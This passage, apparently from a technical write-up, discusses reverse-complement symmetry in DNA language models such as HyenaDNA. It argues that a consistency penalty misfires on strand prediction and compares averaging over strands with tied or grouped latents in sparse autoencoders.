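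Researchers can also impose the wrong symmetry. As a control, *Reverse–Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models* applied its penalty to predicting which strand a gene's promoter came from. Accuracy fell for all three models. HyenaDNA's Matthews correlation dropped from 0.41 to 0.32.

This task does have a symmetry, since reverse complementing a sequence from the plus strand gives one from the minus strand. The prediction should therefore change every time. Without the penalty, HyenaDNA's prediction changed for 85 per cent of sequences. The penalty wrongly required the same answer for both strands. If it had swapped the two labels in one of the predictions before comparing them, it would have encouraged the correct behaviour. A tied two-strand dictionary avoids this mistake because it keeps the strands separate, though latents whose copies differ in meaning may need to stay untied.

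Finally, simpler alternatives to built-in symmetry may be good enough. Averaging predictions over the two DNA strands matched or beat sharing weights on most DNA tasks, and it works with existing models. The closest equivalent for SAEs is to group the latents after training. However, averaging works because the predictions for both strands refer to the same quantity, whereas latents have no such correspondence until someone matches them. Grouping is therefore a weaker substitute for built-in symmetry in SAEs than averaging is in predictive networks.
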